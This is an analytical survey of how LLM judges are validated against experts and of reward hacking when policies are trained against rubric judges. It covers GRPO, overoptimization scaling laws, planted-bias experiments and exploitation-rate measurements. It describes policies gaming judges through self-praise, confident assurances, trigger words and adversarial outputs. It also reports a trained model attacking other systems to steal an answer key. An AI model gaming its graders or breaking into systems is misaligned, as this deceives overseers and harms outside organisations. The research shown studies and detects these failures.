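Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval to choose a judge for PaperBench. They took partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code, and graded them by hand against the rubrics. Five OpenAI models then graded the same leaf criteria. Averaged over the papers, o1 had an F1 of 0.84, o3-mini 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

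These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design has limits that newer models don't remove. Five replications can supply hundreds of criteria, but a judge that misunderstands one program may get many related criteria wrong together, so these criteria provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Starace and colleagues acknowledged that their judge was less accurate than an expert and hoped that others would test judges on submissions meant to fool them. Such tests matter for training because a judge's agreement with experts can fall as the policy changes.

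A rubric's wording affects agreement too. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues saw it fall sharply when a language model expanded and rephrased their criteria.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed validation. Its 16 tasks ask AI agents to analyse microscope images, for example by counting cells or following bacteria as they grow and divide. Each submission gets two scores. For the outcome score, a program compares the agent's output with results from the published study behind the task, or in one case checks that the results have the expected pattern. For the process score, a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, answers 49 to 75 yes-or-no questions about the agent's methods, quality control, figures and documentation.

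To check the judge, a cell biologist among the paper's authors graded 20 runs without seeing its verdicts. The runs covered all 16 tasks and all six agents in the main experiment. The biologist and the judge could each decline to grade an item if the evidence didn't settle it. Both gave a verdict on 922 of the 1,273 items, and the table shows their agreement on these items and on some subsets.

| Items | Number | Agreement | Kappa | Expert's failures that the judge passed |
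|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 922 | 87% | 0.67 | 27% |
| Understanding of the input images | 129 | 98% | 0.87 | 21% |
| Choice and use of tools | 108 | 77% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Critical items, from any part of the rubric | 221 | 97% | 0.52 | 50% |

The judge tended to be lenient. It passed 68 of the 251 items that the expert failed (27%), but failed only 48 of the 671 that the expert passed (7%). It was most lenient on items about the choice and use of tools, such as whether the agent had set parameters by examining the images or had just used the defaults. Pan and colleagues found that the judge tended to give credit on such items based on the agent's own account.

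The critical items, which carry the most weight, show the same pattern as the worked example. Agreement was 97% because the expert failed only eight of the 221 items, and the judge caught four of those eight. Eight failures are too few to establish how often the judge misses one, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.16 to 0.77. But the result does show that 97% agreement gives little reassurance that the judge catches serious faults.

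The published agreement also leaves out items that the expert or the judge declined to answer. The expert decided 163 items that the judge did not. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the expert opening files that the software had not selected for the judge. The expert failed 67 of these items, which brings the expert's total to 318 failures. The judge flagged 183 of them, passed 68 and left 67 undecided. The judge caught 58% of all the failures that the expert found, compared with 73% of those in the 922 shared items.

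### Whether the rubric covers what experts care about

The validation of *Into the Unknown* separates gaps in the rubric from mistakes in applying it. Lee and colleagues gave each original paper's author three follow-ups written by different AI agents, without saying which agent had written which. They asked whether each follow-up met its goal, what major weaknesses the scientist would raise as a reviewer, and whether its quality and impact came close to the original's. They then split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether any rubric criterion addressed each one and, if so, whether the judge's verdict agreed with the scientist's. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

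| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the original's quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubric and the judge reproduced everything the scientists said about the goal. This is good evidence that the rubrics captured what they were meant to, since the scientists set their conditions before seeing any of the AI-written papers. But each rubric came from the same scientist's conditions, and another specialist in the field might have set different ones.

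On major weaknesses, the rubric missed eight of the scientist's criticisms, and the judge disagreed with the scientist on 21 that the rubric did cover. Improving the judge would therefore have helped more than adding criteria. On quality and impact, the rubric missed 18 criticisms and the judge disagreed on another 20, so the rubric and judge together captured fewer than half of the scientist's criticisms.

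Some of the missed criticisms would be hard to turn into a criterion. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story or lead the reader through its findings. The judge disagreed with a scientist who objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two criteria dealt with this, and the judge rated both as fully met because the paper compared its method with several others, even though the comparisons didn't explain the motivation.

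This validation provides little evidence about false alarms, because the standard consists of criticisms. A judge that marked every criterion as unmet would match nearly all of them. None of the three questions involved tracing a paper's numbers to its logs, so the scientists' answers give little direct support for the judge's verdicts on integrity.

We can also learn what experts care about from the reviews they write without a rubric. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected the official human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had AI agents using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. They divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance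 of the correct ones and, for those with at least some significance, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The instructions may have helped the AI reviewers by limiting each to five criticisms. Human reviews averaged 8.8, and a longer list leaves more room for minor points.

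The overlap between reviewers is more informative for rubric writers. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer raised, and another human reviewer raised 25.8% of them. If two specialists reading the same manuscript mostly notice different problems, a rubric based on one specialist's concerns will miss much of what the other would say. Coverage in *Into the Unknown* is probably high largely because the same scientist was on both sides of the comparison.

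About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart. But on a separate measure, which compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers, overlap was 21% among the AI reviewers and 3% among the humans, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human one.

### Total scores and overall verdicts

A judge and an expert can agree on most individual criteria and still produce different total scores. In BIABench, the two agreed on 87% of the items, but the process scores calculated from their verdicts correlated at only r = 0.54. One likely reason is that the judge scored almost every run at 0.5 or higher, and when scores are close together, a few different verdicts can reorder them.

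Neither set of totals was a good indicator of whether the analysis was correct. The expert's process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcome scores. With only 20 runs, the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval −0.48 to 0.31). Still, the expert gave process scores between 0.74 and 0.82 to five runs with outcome scores below 0.1.

One of the failed analyses in BIABench was a count of bright spots formed by a protein in cell nuclei. Codex, a coding agent, used standard methods, produced tables and images, and got 0.87 for process from the judge. But Codex found an average of 1.2 spots per nucleus in normal samples, compared with 36 in the reference. It had set its detection thresholds once and never checked them against the images. Pan and colleagues meant the process score to measure how an agent worked, independently of its final answer, so the high score is not simply a mistake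 by the judge. Still, even a judge that agreed perfectly with the expert could not have used this rubric to tell right results from wrong ones. On an open research problem, there would be no outcome score to use instead.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, compared a judge's overall verdicts with those of real conferences. Their system, The AI Scientist, writes machine-learning papers, and its Automated Reviewer grades them. The reviewer uses a conference's review guidelines instead of a rubric written for each paper. It produces five reviews, then weighs them as an area chair would to decide whether to accept or reject the paper.

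The researchers tested the judge on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that makes its decisions public. One sample contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions may have been in the model's training data. The other contained papers from 2025, after the training data ended. For comparison, the researchers used a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers.

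| | One NeurIPS committee against the other | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Accuracy here is the share of papers on which the reviewer's decision matches the conference's. Rejecting every paper would also have given an accuracy of 0.65 on the older sample, because the conference rejected 65% of those papers. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so a reviewer that rejects everything gets only 0.50. On this measure the Automated Reviewer equalled the human committees in 2025, and Yamada and colleagues conclude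 that it performs comparably to human reviewers.

But the Automated Reviewer and the human committees err in opposite directions. Each NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted few that the other rejected. The Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Both kinds of error count equally in balanced accuracy, but they would have very different effects in training, because a lenient reviewer would often reward work that a committee would turn down.

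The validation also used papers written by people, although the Automated Reviewer is meant to grade papers by The AI Scientist. There is little evidence from human reviewers on those. Yamada and colleagues picked the three most promising by hand and submitted them to an ICLR workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. One scored above the average acceptance threshold. The team itself judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

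### Disagreement among experts as the yardstick

An agreement of 66% or 87% means little unless we know how often two experts would agree on the same work. Kim and colleagues cite the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, in which the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Much of the result for any one paper therefore depended on chance, which no judge could be expected to predict.

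Experts' own mistakes limit how often a judge can agree with them. If two experts each get 10% of yes-or-no criteria wrong, independently of each other, they will agree on 82% of the criteria (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that was never wrong would agree with either expert on 90%. A judge that agrees with one expert on 85% of the criteria could therefore be doing better than a second expert would.

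However, experts sometimes make the same mistakes. If neither expert opens the logs, both will pass a paper with invented data, and a judge that detects the fabrication will appear wrong. Comparing how much the judge disagrees with experts to how much experts disagree with each other shows whether the judge could stand in for another expert of the same kind, but not whether the experts are right.

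BIABench's validation used only one expert, so the judge's 87% agreement with that expert can't be compared with agreement between experts. The judge was almost as good as a colleague if a second cell biologist would have agreed with the first on 88% of items, but had plenty of room for improvement if that figure would have been 97%. *Into the Unknown* likewise relied on each paper's own author. This is a sensible way to test whether a follow-up met that scientist's standard, but it can't show how widely other specialists share the standard.

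Grading the same work repeatedly measures how consistent a judge is, not how well it agrees with experts. In the repeat gradings by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gave a criterion the same rating all four times in about 88% to 90% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 93% to 95%. GPT-6 Astra was also fully consistent on whether each of the 52 submissions passed both integrity and completeness, but it failed all of them, and a judge that failed everything without reading it would have been just as consistent.

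### Why the figures cannot be ranked

JudgeEval's F1 of 0.83, BIABench's kappa of 0.67 and the Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy of 0.66 can't be used to rank the three judges, because they are different measures. The judge in the worked example scored anything from 0.48 to 0.91 on the same 100 verdicts, depending on the measure. Even scores on the same measure may not be comparable if they come from different tasks and different graders.

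Agreement also depends on how much is being judged at once. Each criterion in PaperBench is narrow enough to check on its own. Deciding whether to accept a whole paper requires weighing its strengths against its faults, which two careful reviewers can do differently even when they agree on every fact. Kim and colleagues point out that two reviews can also recommend the same decision but identify entirely different problems. In that case, measuring agreement only on the overall verdict would overstate how reliable a reviewer's reasons are.

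Some studies use pairwise judgments, in which the judge picks the better of two outputs. Random guessing is right half the time, and the judge's accuracy depends heavily on how different the two outputs are. A judge that is equally lenient towards both can still choose correctly every time, so it may do well on pairs and badly on single criteria. A judge that applies every criterion correctly may be unable to choose between two air-filter plans that meet the same criteria, even if an expert clearly prefers one.

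Base rates also differ. BIABench's expert passed 73% of the shared items and 96% of the critical ones, while ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample. Base rates affect the comparison between the Automated Reviewer and the NeurIPS committees, because F1 tends to be lower when acceptances are rarer. If 44% of the papers had been acceptable, a committee with the NeurIPS committees' error rates would have had an F1 of about 0.57 instead of 0.49, which would remove nearly half of the Automated Reviewer's apparent lead in 2025.

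Rankings of judges are more meaningful when the judges grade the same work and are compared with the same expert's verdicts. Pan and colleagues compared three judges this way and found almost identical kappas of 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.66 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Claude Opus 5 passed 33% of the items that the expert had failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed 10% of the items that the expert had passed, twice the share for Claude Opus 5. Someone who mainly wants to avoid rewarding bad work would therefore have reason to prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite the similar kappas.

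## Why training against a judge magnifies its errors

Validation studies such as BIABench's test a judge on work by agents that were not trained on its scores. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy, and the judge then grades the changed policy's outputs. An error that affected few validation outputs can come to affect most outputs in training.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a training method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for mathematics problems. Researchers now also use it with rubrics. As in *PaperGym*, the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training judge scores each one. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers.

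1. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. This gives each answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average) ÷ standard deviation, where rᵢ is the score of answer i.
2. It adjusts the policy so that every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

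To keep the policy from changing too fast, the program limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before training.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead. An answer's advantage is then measured only against the other answers in its group. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why developers often sample many more answers per question with GRPO.

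Suppose the policy writes four plans for the air-filter goal, and the judge gives them 10, 9, 6 and 5 of the 15 points. The average is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 2.06, so the advantages are +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. Now suppose the second plan got three of its nine points for the empty claim that "calculations confirm that twenty schools are sufficient". With a correct grade, it would have had six points and an advantage of −0.39. The judge's mistake on one criterion therefore leads the program to make a below-average plan more likely.

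The mistake also affects more than the one sentence, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes the whole plan more likely, including the empty claim about calculations. A useless sentence can become more common in the same way without any error by the judge, if it happens to appear mostly in good plans.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small error count as much as a large one. If four plans each deserve six points and the judge gives one of them an extra point, that plan's advantage is +1.73. The advantage would be the same if the judge had added only a tenth of a point, because the error is the only difference between the scores. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike in quality, small errors can decide which answers it learns from.

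### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is an error that depends on some feature of the answer, such as self-praise, and recurs whenever that feature appears. Noise varies from one grading to the next and is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

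Suppose a boastful sentence adds half a point to the judge's score on average, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of two points. Nobody could detect the bias from a single grading. Over 400 gradings of answers with that sentence, the average noise has a standard deviation of only 2 ÷ √400, or 0.1 points, so the half-point bias is easy to detect. Training averages out noise in much the same way, through many small updates. Noise makes the sentence more likely in some updates and less likely in others, so its effects largely cancel out, while the changes due to bias add up.

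In GRPO, a judge's bias affects training only if it shifts the scores of some answers to a question more than others. If a judge marks every air-filter plan one point too low, all the scores in the group fall equally and the advantages don't change. But if it gives an extra point for boasting, the answers that boast get higher advantages than they should, and the policy can learn to boast.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in training rewards, reaches a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly delay learning, but they also lower final performance if the amount of training is fixed and the program penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The size of this loss depends strongly on the model. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm, while wrong credit that it can trigger leads to a plateau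 or a collapse. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and the review describes the evidence as thin outside a narrow set of settings.

### From 95% agreement to 70%

Consider a policy whose answers truly meet 5 of the 10 criteria in a rubric. The judge credits every criterion an answer meets, but it also wrongly credits 10% of those the answer doesn't meet. The expected score is 5 + 0.1 × 5, or 5.5. The judge makes an average of 0.5 mistakes per ten criteria, so it agrees with a perfect grader on 95% of criteria.

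Now suppose that the judge credits 60% of the unmet criteria when a paper includes some phrasing, perhaps a confident statement that the work has dealt with every requirement. The table compares this phrasing with a real improvement.

| Answer | Criteria truly met | Expected score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5.5 | 95% |
| Meets one more criterion | 6 | 6.4 | 96% |
| Uses the phrasing | 5 | 8.0 | 70% |
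| Uses the phrasing but meets two fewer criteria | 3 | 7.2 | 58% |

The phrasing raises the score by 2.5 points, nearly three times as much as the real improvement. Once the policy has adopted it, the policy also has less incentive to do better work. Meeting another criterion used to add 0.9 points, because the judge mistakenly credited unmet criteria only 10% of the time, but it now adds 0.4. Giving up a criterion also lowers the score by only 0.4, so the policy loses little by cutting some substance to make room for more assurances.

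A validation study could easily overlook this. If one in a hundred validation answers used the phrasing, overall agreement would be 94.75%, which rounds to 95%. But a group of 64 answers would have a 47% chance of including at least one with the phrasing (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), and that answer would usually have one of the highest scores in its group. Training would make the phrasing more common, and agreement would fall towards 70% even though the judge had not changed.

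Agreement measured before training does not show that the judge will be accurate during training, because training changes the work being judged. *Checking the Checkers* likewise concludes that measuring accuracy once is not enough, since learned judges lose accuracy as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, had already described a version that addresses this problem by continually retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

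The policy may not exploit every bias. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which a checker wrongly gave credit to answers containing a trigger, such as the word "python". When the trigger earned credit every time, training collapsed. When it earned credit 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and one run began to collapse before recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally, probably because correct answers earned credit more reliably than the trigger did. In the ten-criterion example, an answer that met nine criteria without the phrasing would score 9.1, well above 8. But a policy that starts at five criteria would need four separate improvements to get there, while the phrasing raises its score immediately.

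A model can also exploit a judge without using a peculiar phrase. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge school mathematics problems without examples or special training. The answers that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions, so a search for suspicious wording would not have found them.

### The over-optimisation curves

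To see when training stops helping, researchers need to measure true quality throughout a run, which would take a great many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers used these comparisons, usually 90,000, to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they trained policies against the proxies, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

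Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is 0 if the trained policy gives every output the same probability as the initial policy did and grows as the probabilities diverge. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

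where log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. Roughly, α determines how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the gains erode as it moves further away.

The peak is where the slope of this curve is zero. The slope is α − β log d − β, so at the peak log d = α/β − 1, which gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1)

At d*, α − β log d* equals β, so the greatest gain is β × d*. The gold score rises as d approaches d* and falls beyond it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72 with a gain of 1.36. If β is 0.4 instead, the policy can move to d = 4.48 before the gold score falls, and the gain is 1.79. In both cases, the gain is back to zero when d reaches e (about 2.7) times d*.

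The researchers also studied best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n. The gain from this method is d(α − βd), with different constants, and it peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). They fitted this curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers and accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of all sizes, but β was smaller for larger proxies. With a larger proxy, the policy could therefore train further before its gold score peaked, and the peak was higher. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

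The paper also helps explain why noise alone would not make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If the two vary equally, an answer with a proxy score two points above average has a true score about one point above average, with noise accounting for the rest. A developer who selects for high proxy scores would therefore get less improvement than the scores suggest, but selecting harder would never make the answers worse on average. A decline requires another kind of error, or noise with a different distribution. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike those in its training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the proxy would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

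### What later work has confirmed or changed

Quality also rises and then falls in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences between answers, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The general shape therefore has more support than the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula, and the exact location of the peak depends on the formula used.

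Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL that the developer allows. When data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests increasing K in step with log M. A smaller K would waste some of the data, and a larger one would risk over-optimisation.

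*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, unlike policies trained against judges that didn't reason, policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring did very well according to a stronger gold judge. They did so by learning to write adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses in judges. These outputs also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. A rising gold score may therefore mean that the policy has found an error that both the training judge and the gold judge make.

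None of these studies used research output, and a reward model trained on comparisons differs from a judge with a rubric. A developer also can't use the α and β from one experiment to decide when to stop training in another.

### Planting biases in a judge

In ordinary rubric training, several biases operate at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so it is hard to say when hacking began or what caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an environment, CHERRL, with a known bias planted in the reward. One judge scores the answer against the rubric to produce the clean reward. A second judge checks only for the feature that bias rewards. If it finds the feature, the program adds 0.5 to the clean reward, and the policy trains on the total.

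Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time. These rewarded particular words (lexical bias), blessing phrases (tone bias), self-praise (self-praise bias), and a particular structure, such as three sections (format bias). They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on two sets of tasks, neither of which involves research output: VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of health questions.

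Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, with the total reward rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench did not lead to hacking, possibly because the policy produced the rewarded feature so rarely that it had little chance to discover the bonus.

The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the two rewards had passed a threshold and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the most frequent result. The table also shows the estimates of the best detector they tested and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

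| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

On both sets of tasks, hacking began later when the odds ratio was lower. This fits how GRPO works. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so rewarding good work also raises the probability of features that often accompany it. But each set had only three runs, and the biases also differ in other ways. After hacking began, the format bias spread much more slowly than the others. The format was also the hardest feature for the policy to produce. When asked for each feature directly, the policy produced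 the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

The harm also varied with the bias. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. With the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1. With the lexical and tone biases it still rose, to 44.4 and 43.2, but by less than with the clean reward. Some of the hacked models showed little or no decline on Arena-Hard, perhaps because the language model that scores the benchmark has similar biases.

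The detector is an AI agent that searches the training logs for changes in the policy's behaviour. It can see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean reward or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes what the policy may be exploiting, and narrows down when the behaviour started. Its best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step differed from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking emerged gradually and the 12 threshold combinations put the start between steps 301 and 443. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also raised an alert in every run but estimated the start less accurately. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed hacking in three runs.

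These results suggest the detector could help someone investigate a run that has already gone wrong. They give less support for using it as an early warning, because it had the complete log, including steps long after hacking began. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run had only one planted bias, with a fixed bonus, and a real judge's biases may be weaker and harder to separate.

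### Spread to other graded tasks

A policy may learn something more general than the weaknesses of one judge. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 sets of training tasks that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests of its cyber skills, the model then attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, though it had never carried out an unauthorised attack before this training. It still appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, which suggests that the behaviour spread mainly to other graded tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims about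 what a grader rewards, and the later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely. Neither result is specific to rubric judges, so it is uncertain how far training on a rubric alone would have this effect.

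## Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

The air-filter plan could earn undeserved reward because the judge makes an error, such as accepting an empty claim about the number of schools, or because the rubric has a gap, such as the fact that it doesn't mention lingering colds. A better judge would fix the first problem but not the second.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric separately. The tasks were medical and science questions, not research papers or plans. The answers were at most 2,000 tokens long and had no supporting code, data or logs.

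### Two training judges and a reference panel

The researchers, most of them known for earlier work on rubrics at Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO. The questions came with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. The researchers did four main training runs, one with a weak judge and one with a strong judge in each of the two subjects.

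To choose the judges, the researchers had several models grade the untrained policy's answers. They compared each model's verdicts with the majority verdict of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different companies. The panel is a held-out evaluator because its verdicts never affected training. The table gives percentages of all criteria.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreed with panel | Credited, but panel refused | Refused, but panel credited |
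|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that developers still often choose weak judges because they are cheap.

### The exploitation rate

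Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the current version of the policy, called a checkpoint, and had it answer the same 300 test questions. They then looked for criteria that the training judge credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

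Suppose the training judge at first credits an air-filter plan only for taking absences from records. At the next checkpoint, it also credits the comparison between classrooms (5 points), the use of chance (4) and the estimate of whether twenty schools are enough (3), for 12 new points in total. All three panel members reject the credit for the estimate, and two reject the credit for the comparison. Only credit that all three reject counts as wrong, so the rate is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.

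| Subject | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Some wrong credit would appear even if the policy exploited nothing. In medicine, the untrained policy earned about 25% of the available reward from the panel. If the panel credits 25% of criteria, a judge with GPT-4o-mini's error rates would miss 6.8 points of that credit and wrongly add 10.3. It would then credit 28.5% of criteria, and 36% of its credit (10.3 ÷ 28.5) would be wrong. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 18%. These estimates are rough, partly because they rely on the panel's majority verdicts, but they are close to the measured 39% and 15–21%. The strong judge's steady rate in medicine may therefore reflect little more than its ordinary mistakes, and the evidence of exploitation is the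 rise in the weak judge's rate. In science, the calculation gives 43% for the weak judge, well below its first measurement of 63%, and 17% for the strong judge, slightly below its measured range.

The rate can also rise because there is less real improvement. If the judge first gives 61 correct new credits and 39 wrong ones, and later gives 21 correct and 39 wrong, the rate goes from 39% to 65% although the number of wrong credits hasn't changed. The scores help to show what happened in the weak-judge runs. The training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, but the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Training against a weak judge did improve the answers by the panel's standard, but the later gains in the training judge's reward did not reflect further improvement.

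Scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, followed a similar course. The policy trained against the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 in 200 steps, then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. The researchers also trained models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge in medicine. Both reached higher panel scores than the smaller model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

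In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues planted the judge's bias themselves, so they knew what the policy was exploiting. Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that the judges made on their own, which is more realistic, but had to infer each error from the panel's disagreement.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all four judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types. The criteria and plans in the table are invented examples of what each type might look like in research.

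| Type of error | Share of cases | Invented criterion | Invented plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | States how many schools the study needs and shows the calculation | "The study needs twenty schools." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that nobody in the room knows whether the filter is in | "The unit makes the same noise with and without its filter." |
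| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Allows for pupils in the same classroom infecting one another | "The analysis adjusts for the number of pupils in each classroom." |

Most errors of the first type occurred when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The judges' instructions required them to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, so the weak judge was not simply following a lenient rule.

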